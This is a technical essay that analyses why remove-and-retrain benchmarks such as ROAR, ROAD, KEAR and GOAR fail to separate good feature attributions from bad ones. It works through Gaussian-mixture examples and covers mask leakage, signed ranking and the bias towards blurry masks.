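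Salih's real data contain partly redundant columns. A linear regression predicting wine quality explained 29% of the variance with all columns and 26% without alcohol content, the top-ranked column. Also deleting density, the next column, reduced this to 15%. The second drop was about four times as large as the first, presumably because density had partly replaced alcohol content as a predictor.

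Some of Salih's other results depend less on how much information the remaining columns carry. In a diabetes dataset, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.67 after one late deletion. Salih attributes this to the remaining columns working better together, but deleting a column cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. The classes are evenly split, so a model that labels everyone diabetic would also score 0.67, and the rise may well be an artefact of the metric.

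### Two attributions, one score

The second pitfall Park and colleagues describe is that ROAR cannot distinguish attributions that differ only on the relevant coordinates. In their example, again with one data point per class, the two images differ by dx = (1, 2, ε), where ε is the classifier's threshold, so only the first two pixels are relevant. One method gives both images the attribution (1, 2, 0), and another gives them (2, 1, 0). A good benchmark should prefer the first attribution, because it points almost exactly along dx and the second clearly does not.

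ROAR gives the two attributions the same result. It removes pixel 2 first under the first attribution, leaving a difference of (1, 0, ε), and pixel 1 first under the second, leaving (0, 2, ε). Each difference still contains one relevant coordinate, which is enough for perfect accuracy. After two removals, the difference is (0, 0, ε) under both attributions, and accuracy drops for both. Park and colleagues make the same argument about ROAD with the same numbers.

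They attribute this to all-or-none removal. A pixel keeps all its information until the test deletes it, so a single untouched pixel can keep accuracy from falling. They conclude that a test should remove information gradually.

Adding noise to the example shows that this diagnosis is incomplete. Each data point becomes a Gaussian class, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, and we assume ε is negligible. The table shows the best accuracy before and after one removal.

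| Noise σ | Nothing removed | Larger difference removed | Smaller difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

At σ = 1, the attribution (1, 2, 0) removes the larger difference and leaves an accuracy of 0.69, while (2, 1, 0) leaves 0.84. The test correctly ranks (1, 2, 0) higher, by 15 points, even though removal is still all-or-none. At σ = 0.1, a classifier with only the weaker pixel would make about one mistake in 3.5 million images, so the two attributions would again be indistinguishable on any ordinary test set.

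In this example, the test fails only when a surviving pixel's signal far exceeds its noise. Accuracy stays above 99% while D is above about 4.65, and the weaker pixel alone is enough for this once σ is below about 0.21. Very heavy noise also shrinks the gap between the two attributions, because every accuracy approaches 50%, but their order stays correct.

At low noise, D still distinguishes the two attributions, but accuracy is not sensitive enough to do so. At σ = 0.1, D is 10 after one removal and 20 after the other.

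Noise helps ROAR distinguish attributions only when they rank the pixels differently. ROAR uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot distinguish (1, 2, 0) from (1, 20, 0) at any noise level.

### Conditions for the failure

These calculations suggest four conditions under which classes stay separable and removal tells us little about the quality of an attribution:

- many pixels are each sufficient, or nearly sufficient, to identify the class;
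- the signal in the surviving pixels is large compared with their noise;
- the pixels are strongly redundant, so that those left can replace those removed;
- the test stops before it reaches the last informative pixels.

The conditions need not all hold at once. The first two are enough to bring accuracy to its ceiling even if the pixels are independent, as in the ρ = 0 column. Redundancy can keep the accuracy curve flat well below the ceiling, as at ρ = 0.5, where no single pixel has a strong signal. The fourth condition is necessary in either case, because accuracy falls to chance once no informative pixels are left.

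The failure is more likely when there are many pixels. Reyero Lobo and colleagues study Gaussian classes whose mean differences all have the same size, where each pixel is missing independently with the same probability. They prove that the accuracy lost shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows, if the signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed and the noise doesn't vanish too quickly in any direction.

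### When each image has its own mask

The formula assumes one mask for the whole dataset, but ROAR gives each image its own. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that if the masks are random and independent of both the images and the labels, the best error rate is the average of the error rates for the individual masks, weighted by how often each mask occurs. In the noisy example with σ = 1, removing pixel 1 or pixel 2 by coin toss gives an accuracy of (0.69 + 0.84)/2, or 0.77, so the random baseline falls between the two attributions, as it should.

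Reaching that average requires a classifier that can apply a different rule to each mask. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, when images have three or more pixels and removed pixels are filled with constant values, a linear classifier can do this for every choice of class means only if the pixels are uncorrelated. A neural network is more flexible, but it would have to learn to handle all of the about 75 million ways to keep 6 pixels out of 64. A retrained network may therefore fall short of the best accuracy for reasons unrelated to the attribution.

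Attribution masks are harder to handle because they depend on the image. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give an example with two Gaussian values in which the second is missing whenever the first is positive. Among the inputs with that mask, the first value is always positive, so its distribution is no longer Gaussian and the formula does not apply.

Choosing which pixel to remove based on the image can give higher or lower accuracy than removing the same pixel from every image. Suppose an image has two independent pixels with unit noise, and their means are (1, 1) in one class and (−1, −1) in the other. If the same pixel is removed from every image, the best possible accuracy is 0.84. Removing the pixel with the larger value raises this to 0.89, because the remaining value is also a lower limit on the missing one. Removing the pixel further from zero, which is the stronger evidence in that image,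 lowers it to 0.76.

In this example, the class cannot be inferred from the choice of removed pixel alone, because each pixel is as likely to be removed in one class as in the other. When the classes tend to lose different pixels, the mask itself is evidence of the class, which is the concern behind ROAD and Eval-X. Rong and colleagues handle that case by separating the class information in the mask from the information in the remaining pixel values.

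## What does the Gaussian-mixture experiment show?

Park and colleagues support their argument with two demonstrations on artificial data from two Gaussian classes, a two-dimensional picture and a 64-dimensional experiment. In the experiment, the classes differ equally in every pixel and the noise is independent, so the accuracy formula is easy to apply. The accuracies below come from that formula and are not published results.

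### The two-dimensional picture

The figure shows two clouds of points, one for each class. A black arrow marks the attribution for one point, and a red arrow marks the direction in which the benchmark moves that point. Under ROAR and ROAD, the red arrow follows the pixel basis and is unrelated to the black arrow. The clouds remain separate after the move, so a retrained classifier can still draw a boundary between them. Park and colleagues conclude that neither a good nor a bad attribution can lower accuracy here, so the test cannot compare them.

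For example, suppose the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the noise in each pixel has variance 0.3. The best accuracy is 99.5% with both pixels, 96.6% with either one alone and 50% with neither. Removing pixel 1 projects both classes onto the vertical axis, and removing pixel 2 projects them onto the horizontal axis. Either way, the class means are then 2 apart instead of 2.83. Removing one pixel therefore lowers accuracy slightly, and by the same amount whether the attribution points along the line between the class means or at right angles to it.

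### The 64-dimensional experiment

The larger dataset has one class centred on (1, …, 1) and another on (−1, …, −1), with 64 coordinates each. Park and colleagues write the noise as 0.3**I**, where **I** is the identity matrix, so every pixel is equally noisy and no two pixels share noise. They train a small fully connected network and compute its input gradient v for each image. The gradient is parallel to the difference between the class means, which is the best direction an attribution could have on these data.

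They then spoil the gradient by a controlled amount:

v_λ = λv + (1 − λ)w,

where w is a random vector of length one, with every direction equally likely. At λ = 1 the attribution is the true direction, and at λ = 0 it is pure noise. A benchmark with separating power should give better scores as λ rises.

The attributions in this family differ greatly in quality. In 64 dimensions, a random direction is within about 7° of perpendicular to any given direction in two cases out of three. If v is also scaled to length one, v_λ is typically about 84° from the true direction at λ = 0.1, 45° at λ = 0.5 and 6° at λ = 0.9.

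ROAR and ROAD each produced nearly the same curve for every λ, and the plotted symbols overlap. Under GOAR, which moves each image against its attribution vector instead of deleting pixels, performance fell sooner and further the closer the attribution was to the true direction.

### Why the curves coincide

Ideally, v has the same value in all 64 pixels. Adding λv then adds the same constant to every score, and multiplying w by 1 − λ shrinks the differences between the scores. Neither step changes the order of the scores, so v_λ and w give the same ranking for every λ below 1.

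A four-pixel version shows this. Let v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.1, −0.7, 0.7, −0.1), which are perpendicular and have length one.

| λ | Scores v_λ | Angle from the true direction | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.10, −0.70, 0.70, −0.10) | 90° | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 0.2 | (0.18, −0.46, 0.66, 0.02) | 76° | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 0.5 | (0.30, −0.10, 0.60, 0.20) | 45° | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 0.9 | (0.46, 0.38, 0.52, 0.44) | 6° | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
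| 1 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0° | tie |

In the first four rows, ROAR would remove the same pixels in the same order. In the last row, the order is arbitrary or depends on small irregularities in the trained network's gradient.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, also object that removal tests in general, including ROAR and ROAD, give the same score to attributions that rank the features in the same order, however much their values differ.

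In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues prove the relevant special case, that adding a constant to every score does not change the result. Their theorem covers tests that keep the original model, including insertion tests, which start from an uninformative image and restore the top-ranked pixels first. The proof uses only the fact that the pixels' order stays the same, so it also applies to ROAR. In their example, a photograph of an oystercatcher, adding 5% or 10% of the highest score to every pixel of a Guided Backprop heatmap leaves the insertion score unchanged.

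Walker and colleagues consider this a defect because the constant changes the ratios between the pixels' scores. In an ordinary heatmap, such a constant would look like a haze over the picture, but in the mixture it is the entire signal, and the differences between pixels are all noise. The result of a test that uses only the order of the scores therefore depends only on noise.

### Equal pixels

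Identical rankings are enough to explain the result, but the curves would coincide even if the rankings differed. In the four-pixel example, ranking by magnitude gives the order 3, 2, 1, 4 at λ = 0.2 and 3, 1, 4, 2 at λ = 0.9. This change in order would not affect accuracy, because the pixels are interchangeable and accuracy depends only on how many are left.

The notation 0.3**I** normally means that the variance is 0.3, but programs often take the standard deviation as input. The table gives the best accuracy for both readings.

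| Pixels left, of 64 | 0.3 is the variance | 0.3 is the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 96.6% | 99.96% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

A retrained network should easily reach these accuracies, even when every image has a different mask. The best rule is to add up all 64 values and check whether the total is positive. Removed pixels are set to zero and add nothing to the sum, so the same rule works for every mask.

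ROAD's fill changes little because its replacement values are averages of surviving pixels, so the total is still a sum of surviving pixels with positive weights. Ignoring the small noise that ROAD adds, the sign of the total is right at least 96.6% of the time as long as one pixel remains.

Park and colleagues explain the overlapping curves by their second pitfall, that accuracy drops only after all the relevant coordinates have been removed. This explains why the curves are flat, but not why they coincide. If we raise the noise to a standard deviation of 4, the best accuracy is 98% with all 64 pixels, 92% with 32, 73% with six and 60% with one. The curve now falls steadily, but it is still the same for every λ. In the earlier example with differences of 1 and 2, ROAR could rank the better attribution higher once noise was added, because one pixel was more informative than the other. Here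 all the pixels are equally informative, so adding noise does not help ROAR distinguish the attributions.

A ranking that follows the noise in each image is an exception. Because the gradient is constant here, Gradient × Input ranks pixels by how strongly they support the image's class. Removing the top 58 leaves the six with the weakest support. Their values average close to zero in both classes, whereas six randomly chosen pixels would average close to 1 or −1. ROAR could therefore probably distinguish Gradient × Input from a random ranking on these data, at least at high removal levels. The experiment shows that ROAR cannot distinguish the members of the v_λ family, not that it gives every attribution on this dataset the same score.

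### Would using the magnitudes help?

The order of the scores discards the signal, so a test that also uses their sizes might do better. Walker and colleagues propose such a test, called Magnitude Aligned Scoring. As pixels are restored, its insertion version tracks the model's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the share of the total attribution restored so far. The score is the average confidence minus the average gap between the two curves, so higher is better.

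On the mixture, this test would score a random vector above the true direction. Suppose the test starts from an image of zeros and the model is well trained. Restoring one pixel is usually enough to bring the model's confidence close to 1. The true direction gives every pixel 1/64 of the attribution, so the restored pixels' share rises slowly in a straight line, far from the confidence curve. A random vector has some large entries and many small ones, so the share rises faster and stays closer to the curve. The true direction scores about 0.5 and the random vector about 0.7.

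An attribution does well on the test when each pixel's score is proportional to the change in output when that pixel is restored. In the mixture, the first pixel restored produces nearly all of the change, whichever pixel it is. Dividing the credit fairly among the 64 interchangeable pixels gives them equal scores, which cannot be proportional to such unequal changes.

### The same data in rotated axes

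The mixture is also well suited to testing the first pitfall, the dependence on coordinates. We can rotate the axes so that the first points along (1, …, 1). The class means become (8, 0, …, 0) and (−8, 0, …, 0), because each lies at a distance of √64 = 8 from the origin. The noise remains 0.3**I**, since it is the same in every direction. The true attribution rotates with the data and now has a single nonzero entry, while a random direction is still random. The architecture of a fully connected network does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, so the rotation should not put it at a disadvantage the way it would a convolutional network.

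Suppose ROAR now ranks coordinates by the magnitude of their scores. If the scores come from the true direction, ROAR removes the first coordinate first, and accuracy falls to 50% because the remaining 63 contain only noise. If the ranking is random, the first coordinate is still present after k removals with probability 1 − k/64. The classifier is almost always right on images that keep it and right half the time on the others, so average accuracy is about 1 − k/128, or 75% at k = 32.

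The table gives approximate best accuracies for attributions between these extremes, again assuming that v has length one and that each image has its own w.

| λ | Angle from the true direction | Pixel axes, 1 or 32 removed | Rotated axes, 1 removed | Rotated axes, 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 100% | 99% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 100% | 97% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 72° | 100% | 73% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 45° | 100% | 50% | 50% |
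| 1 | 0° | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With better axes, the same test on the same data now separates bad attributions from good ones, but not good ones from perfect ones. The test still depends only on the order of the scores, and even an attribution 45° off the true direction ranks the first coordinate highest in practically every image.

This also works when the signal lies along several axes, provided that only some of the axes carry it and the test removes all of those. The earlier example with 32 informative pixels out of 64 meets these conditions, as does the 16-coordinate data of Hooker and colleagues. The results on their dataset and on the mixture both follow from how the data were constructed. Hooker and colleagues placed the signal on a few axes, so removal can detect it. Park and colleagues spread it evenly over all the axes, so no order of removal is better than another.

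### Why the rotated test needs magnitudes

Park and colleagues define ROAR as removing the pixels with the highest attribution values, so pixels with large negative scores are removed last. This does not matter in the original axes, because adding a constant to every score or subtracting one preserves their order, but it would ruin the test in the rotated axes.

The gradient of each class's own score points towards that class, so the true attribution is (1, 0, …, 0) for images of class 1 and (−1, 0, …, 0) for images of class 2. Signed ranking removes the first coordinate first from class 1 and last from class 2. After one removal, class 1 images have a zero in that coordinate, while class 2 images still have a value near −8. A retrained network can tell them apart almost perfectly until all 64 coordinates are gone. Under signed ranking, the true direction would therefore score worse than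 a random ranking, which lowers accuracy to 75% once half the coordinates are removed.

Ranking by magnitude avoids this. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* calls this variant |ROAR|. Gradient × Input with signed ranking also avoids it, because the gradient and the first coordinate are both negative in class 2, so their product is positive.

### What follows from the experiment

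The experiment proves that ranking pixels can discard everything that distinguishes a good attribution vector from a bad one. The calculation shows that the curves' overlap is not an accident of training and would remain with more data, a larger network or finer removal steps.

All 64 pixels matter equally in the Gaussian-mixture experiment, so no ranking of them is better than another, and a test of rankings ought to give every ranking the same score. The experiment therefore does not prove that ROAR judged any ranking wrongly. Park and colleagues measure quality by direction, which GOAR uses and ROAR ignores, so the experiment favours GOAR by design. That is a fair choice if the aim is to compare vectors.

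The scores can be wrong even when the ranking is not. At λ = 0, all the pixels support the class equally, but about half get negative scores, as if they counted against it. A heatmap of this attribution would be random speckle, while a heatmap of the true one would be a uniform colour. Someone looking at the two would draw different conclusions about the model, but ROAR would give both attributions the same score.

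## What else can stop a benchmark from separating good attributions from bad?

In the Gaussian mixture, ROAR failed because all pixels were equally informative. Photographs can make a removal benchmark unreliable in three other ways. They contain objects, so the mask may reveal the label. Their classes share parts, so ranking by signed scores may leave strong evidence in place. Their neighbouring pixels look alike, so the benchmark may favour blurry masks. These problems can arise without any change of coordinates, so a poor ROAR result on photographs is not in itself evidence against the pixel basis.

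### Masks that reveal the label

Suppose a classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The object is gone, but the hole is where the object was, so a retrained network only has to find the hole. Accuracy stays at 100%, and a correct attribution gets the worst possible score. Rong and colleagues, who give this example, call the problem class information leakage. They analyse it with an identity:

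I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

- I(x′; C) is the information that the filled image x′ gives about the class C.
- I(C; x′ | M) is the feature information, or what the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask M. A removal benchmark should measure this quantity.
- I(C; M) is the mask information, or what the mask reveals on its own.
- I(C; M | x′) is the mitigator, or what the mask would still add for someone who already has the filled image.

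In the left-or-right task, if both sides are equally common and the background is uninformative, the feature information after removal is zero and the mask information is one bit. A flat grey fill shows exactly which pixels are missing, so knowing the mask adds no information beyond the filled image. The mitigator is therefore zero, and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With the same mask but a fill that continued the background so well that nobody could find the hole, the mitigator would be one bit and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

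Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a network on the masks of CIFAR-10 images, without any pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The same method's ROAR accuracy was never above 76%, so the masks could account for all of it. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed value, a second network learned to tell them from original pixels almost without error, which means the mitigator was close to zero.

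ROAD's noisy interpolation leaves the class information in the mask but makes the mask harder to detect in the image. The table shows the effect on retrained accuracy, in per cent, for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10. The generated fill comes from a generative network trained to complete images.

| Removal order | Pixels removed | Fixed fill | Interpolated fill | Generated fill |
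|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 50% | 75.0 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Highest scores first | 90% | 65.2 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| Lowest scores first | 50% | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Lowest scores first | 90% | 76.9 | 72.8 | 68.7 |

A leak raises accuracy in both removal orders. This counts against an attribution when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and in its favour when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first. With the fixed fill, this method was the worst of four variants of Integrated Gradients under highest-first removal and the best under lowest-first removal. With interpolation, it was the best in both orders. Switching from the fixed fill to interpolation also raised the correlation between the two orders' rankings of all eight methods tested from −0.01 to 0.61.

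Rong and colleagues conclude that leakage might explain a major share of the earlier inconsistency. Their caution is appropriate, because a new fill changes the content of the picture as well as the visibility of the mask. Interpolation also cannot hide a mask completely. If the filled image and the mask both depend on the class, they must share some information about it.

Another solution is to choose masks without reference to the image or its label, as *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does. This makes I(C; M) exactly zero. But the attribution then no longer decides which pixels the test deletes, so the test has to use the attribution scores in some other way.

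A benchmark that reduces leakage may still fail to separate two good methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD as a check against leakage, testing its new method on three ImageNet classifiers. On two of them, when the most influential pixels are removed first, the new method's score differs from a competitor's by about 0.001 to 0.003, while the standard deviation between random seeds is up to 0.003.

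A classifier trained only on the masks can distinguish leakage from coordinate dependence. On the mixture of Park and colleagues, it would do no better than chance, because the random vector that sets the order of removal is unrelated to the class, so leakage can't explain ROAR's failure there. If the classifier does about as well as ROAR's retrained network, as on CIFAR-10, leakage is enough to explain the result without the pixel basis. An experimenter can also remove the same pixels from every image, so that the mask carries no information about the class, and then repeat the test in other axes.

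### Strong evidence with negative scores

Ranking pixels by signed score, which would ruin ROAR in the rotated mixture, can also distort it on photographs. ROAR then removes pixels with large negative scores last, even though they can be very informative, since a pixel usually gets a negative score because it supports some other class. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this distortion the Sign issue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*.

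Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a feature appears in 80% of truck images, 40% of car images and no others. It scores positively for trucks and negatively for cars. Before removal, a third of the images with this feature are cars. ROAR then deletes the feature from the trucks and leaves it in the cars, so every image that still shows it is a car. The information the feature gives about whether an image is a car rises from 0.04 to 0.15 bits. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is the one in the paper's main theorem.

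Secondary evidence for a class, as Cai and colleagues use the term, consists of features that are informative about the class, but less so than its primary evidence, and more informative about some other class. According to the theorem, these features become more informative about the first class after ROAR's removal step.

The proof uses an approximation that is accurate only when few images lose the feature, so the conclusion can fail when many do. For example, suppose there are three equally common classes, and a feature appears in 95% of images in the first, 10% in the second and none in the third. If ROAR deletes the feature only from the first class, the information it gives about the second falls from 0.11 to 0.05 bits, because the feature was strong evidence against the second class and the deletion removes that evidence. The Sign issue is therefore a common risk, but it does not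 occur in every dataset with shared features.

Pixels on the object itself can also have negative attributions. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which converts class scores into probabilities that add up to one. A pixel can raise the score of the correct class and still lower its probability, if it raises other scores more. Suppose three classes start with equal scores, and a pixel adds 1 to the score of the correct class, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. The probability of the correct class falls from 33% to 24%. A correct attribution for that probability would be negative at this pixel, and ROAR would keep the pixel.

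Cai and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and STL10 (larger photographs, also in ten classes). They removed 90% of the pixels and retrained five times, using both ROAR and its reverse, which they call KEAR (keep and retrain). ROAR leaves the lowest-ranked 10% of the pixels, while KEAR leaves the highest-ranked 10%. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

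| Dataset and test | Random | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, KEAR (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10, ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10, KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

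Every method does worse than random under ROAR, although Integrated Gradients on STL10 is within the spread of the random runs. ROAR and KEAR also rank the methods differently. ROAR ranks the input gradient first on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Integrated Gradients first on STL10. KEAR ranks Integrated Gradients first on all three datasets, but its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between runs.

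For the input gradient and SmoothGrad, the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels gives slightly higher accuracy than the highest-ranked tenth on CIFAR-10 and STL10. This is to be expected, because a negative gradient means that darkening the pixel would raise the class score, so the pixel can matter as much as one with a positive gradient. The signs of Integrated Gradients do distinguish pixels that support the class from pixels that oppose it, and its top tenth is more informative than its bottom tenth on all three datasets.

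Leakage inflates KEAR's scores. Cai and colleagues fill the removed pixels with the attribution's reference value, which a network can learn to recognise, and their tables include no results for a classifier that sees only the mask. Some of the attributions' advantage over random pixels may therefore come from the shape of the mask.

They also propose two faster tests. KAFT (keep and fine-tune) adjusts the explained model on a fifth of the training images instead of training a new one. KAFT-C adjusts only the final classification layer, on a tenth of the images, and is about a hundred times faster than KEAR. On all three datasets, both tests put the attribution methods in the same order as KEAR, with Integrated Gradients first, then SmoothGrad, then input gradient.

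Ranking by magnitude is again the most direct remedy. The tables report results for this ranking only for the version that adjusts the final layer. At 90% removal on MNIST, accuracy was 32.9% for random pixels, 22.1% for the input gradient and 11.4% for Integrated Gradients, so both methods now beat random. On STL10 the gains were about two points or less. On CIFAR-10 no method beat random, so something other than sign must limit the test there.

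Cai and colleagues regard their tests as sound partly because Integrated Gradients comes first, as they expect from theory. On ImageNet, they combined KAFT-C and magnitude removal into one score, the area between the two accuracy curves. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on SwinT, a transformer. They attribute the low score to Integrated Gradients itself, suggesting that its gradients saturate along the path from the reference image or that interacting features cancel out. They may be right, but agreement with theory is weak support for a benchmark if disagreement counts against the attribution method rather than the benchmark.

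Ranking features by the magnitude of their attributions, without changing the axes, separates the effect of sign from coordinate dependence. For the Gaussian mixture in pixel axes, ranking this way does not change accuracy, so sign cannot explain why the curves overlap there.

The sign issue is relevant to the original ROAR study because VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared produce no negative scores, so ROAR already ranks them by magnitude. Cai and colleagues argue that comparing them with signed methods made ROAR look better at separating attributions than it was. This can explain only part of the gap, because Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single estimate helped far less than squaring and averaging many.

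### Blurry masks

Spatial smoothness may explain some of the remaining gap. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR favours blurry masks whether or not they reflect the model. Seo also co-wrote the GOAR paper.

Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. Let A be the heatmap for an image X, let Z stand for the trained model and the attribution method, and let k be an operation, such as blurring, that uses only the heatmap. Then

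I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

The comparison holds the image fixed because a heatmap depends on the image as well as the model. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the model, even if it improves the ROAR score.

Song and colleagues prove that a score can improve even when all of that information disappears. Their example has two pixels, X₁ and X₂, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and the label equals X₁. The heatmap is (2, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability, depending on which pixel the model-side variable Z marks as important. ROAR removes the marked pixel, which leaves X₁ in place half the time, so the best retrained classifier is right 75% of the time.

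If we replace both entries of the heatmap with their sum and subtract a small number from the second, the result is always (3, slightly less than 3), so it reveals nothing about Z. ROAR then removes X₁ every time, and accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible score. If the operation had favoured the second pixel, accuracy would have risen to 100%. The example proves that the failure can happen, but not that it is common.

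Blurring can also improve a heatmap without violating the inequality. A blurred heatmap contains no more information than the original, but it can estimate importance better because averaging removes noise. To show that mask shape itself matters, one needs masks that contain no information about the model. Song and colleagues compared two such masks on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining, in per cent.

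| Area removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neither leakage nor sign can explain these differences, because both masks are random. Position may explain some of them, because a rectangle covering most of the image always includes the centre, where the bird probably is. Position matters less when the masks cover only 10% of the image, but the rectangle still lowers accuracy by almost ten points more than scattered pixels do.

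Song and colleagues then smoothed real heatmaps on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200. They used two simple filters, a Gaussian filter that averages nearby scores and a max-pooling filter that replaces each score with the highest one in its three-by-three neighbourhood. Nine kinds of heatmap, including baselines, at three removal levels on the three datasets gave 81 comparisons per filter. Under ROAR, smoothing lowered accuracy in 74 comparisons with max-pooling and 76 with the Gaussian filter. With ROAD's fill, the counts were 76 and 78 respectively. These counts compare averages over five runs, and some of the differences are small.

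The main exception was Grad-CAM, which computes its heatmap from a late layer of the network. This heatmap is already smooth and low-resolution, so more smoothing changes little.

Smoothness also predicts how unsmoothed methods rank. Song and colleagues measured it by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask entries, which is low for blurry masks. A linear fit to total variation explained 82 to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and removal level. But each fit covers only a few methods, and smoother methods may also be better. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence because they change the smoothness of a given heatmap.

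Earlier evidence comes from a different group of methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced an attribution method called InputIBA, which did slightly worse than Grad-CAM under ROAR on CIFAR-10. The paper suggested that Grad-CAM's smoother heatmaps might be the reason. After smoothing, InputIBA did about as well as Grad-CAM.

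### Mask shape and the pixel basis

Shape matters because neighbouring pixels are redundant. If a test removes scattered pixels, the surviving neighbours still show roughly what was there. If it removes a block, they are gone too. A Gaussian example shows the size of the effect. Take 64 pixels in eight patches of eight. The class means differ by 1 in every pixel, the noise has unit variance, and pixels have a correlation of 0.9 within a patch and zero between patches. The accuracy formula gives these results:

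| Pixels left | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 64 | 93% |
| 8, one in each patch | 92% |
| 8, chosen at random | about 88% |
| 8, all in one patch | 70% |

Every pixel is equally informative on its own, so the differences between the last three rows come entirely from the arrangement.

In the same example, we can rotate the axes within each patch so that one coordinate is proportional to the patch's average and the other seven describe contrasts between its pixels. The average then contains all of the patch's class information. Removing seven averages lowers accuracy to 70%, which takes 56 removals in pixel axes. But removing a whole patch has the same effect in both sets of axes, because it removes all eight coordinates. Rotations within patches therefore don't affect a test that removes whole patches, although the test still depends on how the image is divided.

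The CUB-200 results also limit how far the coordinate argument applies to photographs. Removing a rectangle of pixels that covered half the image reduced accuracy to 28%, so a test in the pixel basis can erase class information if the removed pixels form a large enough region.

To distinguish the blur bias from coordinate dependence, one could smooth each pixel's attribution score over randomly chosen partner pixels, using the same partners for every image. This keeps the same axes, but the partners are no longer redundant neighbours. If redundancy between neighbours causes the bias, ordinary smoothing should improve the ROAR score and smoothing over random partners should not. In the Gaussian mixture, neither kind of smoothing would change the result.

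### Scores below random

These causes can act together. The Sign issue overlaps with leakage. In the car and truck example, the surviving feature identifies cars because the mask treats the two classes differently. Interpolation would not fully fix this, because it can hide the hole in a truck image but leaves the feature visible in a car image. Smoothing may reduce leakage as well as redundancy, because a blurry mask follows the object's outline less closely. The similar results with ROAD's fill suggest that reduced leakage is not the whole explanation.

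These problems differ in whether they can make an attribution score below random. Fully interchangeable pixels produce only ties, as in the Gaussian mixture. Leakage can produce scores below random because an attribution's masks may reveal the label, while random masks do not. The Sign issue can also produce them, because random removal deletes a shared feature equally often from every class that has it.

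The blur bias is a less likely explanation for such scores. Random pixels are already widely scattered, so an attribution would have to spread its removals even more evenly to do worse than random because of their shape alone, as in the row with one survivor per patch. The blur bias can more easily explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared do so much better than random.

The sign of the attribution scores is the explanation with the most direct support for the below-random results in the original ROAR study. Hooker and colleagues used a fixed fill throughout, so leakage was possible for every attribution method, but squaring the scores moved the basic methods from below random to slightly above it. Leakage may still have contributed, because squaring also changes the masks and therefore what they reveal about the label.

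## Does moving data along the attribution direction give a better test?

Park and colleagues propose GOAR (Geometric Remove-and-Retrain) as a replacement for pixel removal. GOAR moves the whole image in the direction opposite to its attribution vector instead of blanking the highest-scored pixels. The result then depends on the sizes and signs of all the scores, whereas ROAR uses only their order. But the shifted images are no longer realistic, so GOAR has to repair them with a generative model.

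### The procedure

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution vector v for every image x.
2. Choose a length for the shift, scale v to that length and replace x with x − v.
3. Add a small amount of random noise w, which gives x − v + w.
4. Pass the result through a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images in many small steps, to get a realistic image nearby.
5. Train a new classifier on the repaired images and record which ones it misclassifies.
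6. Repeat with longer shifts. Once any of the retrained classifiers has misclassified an image, that image counts as lost for good.

The attribution method that loses images fastest gets the best score.

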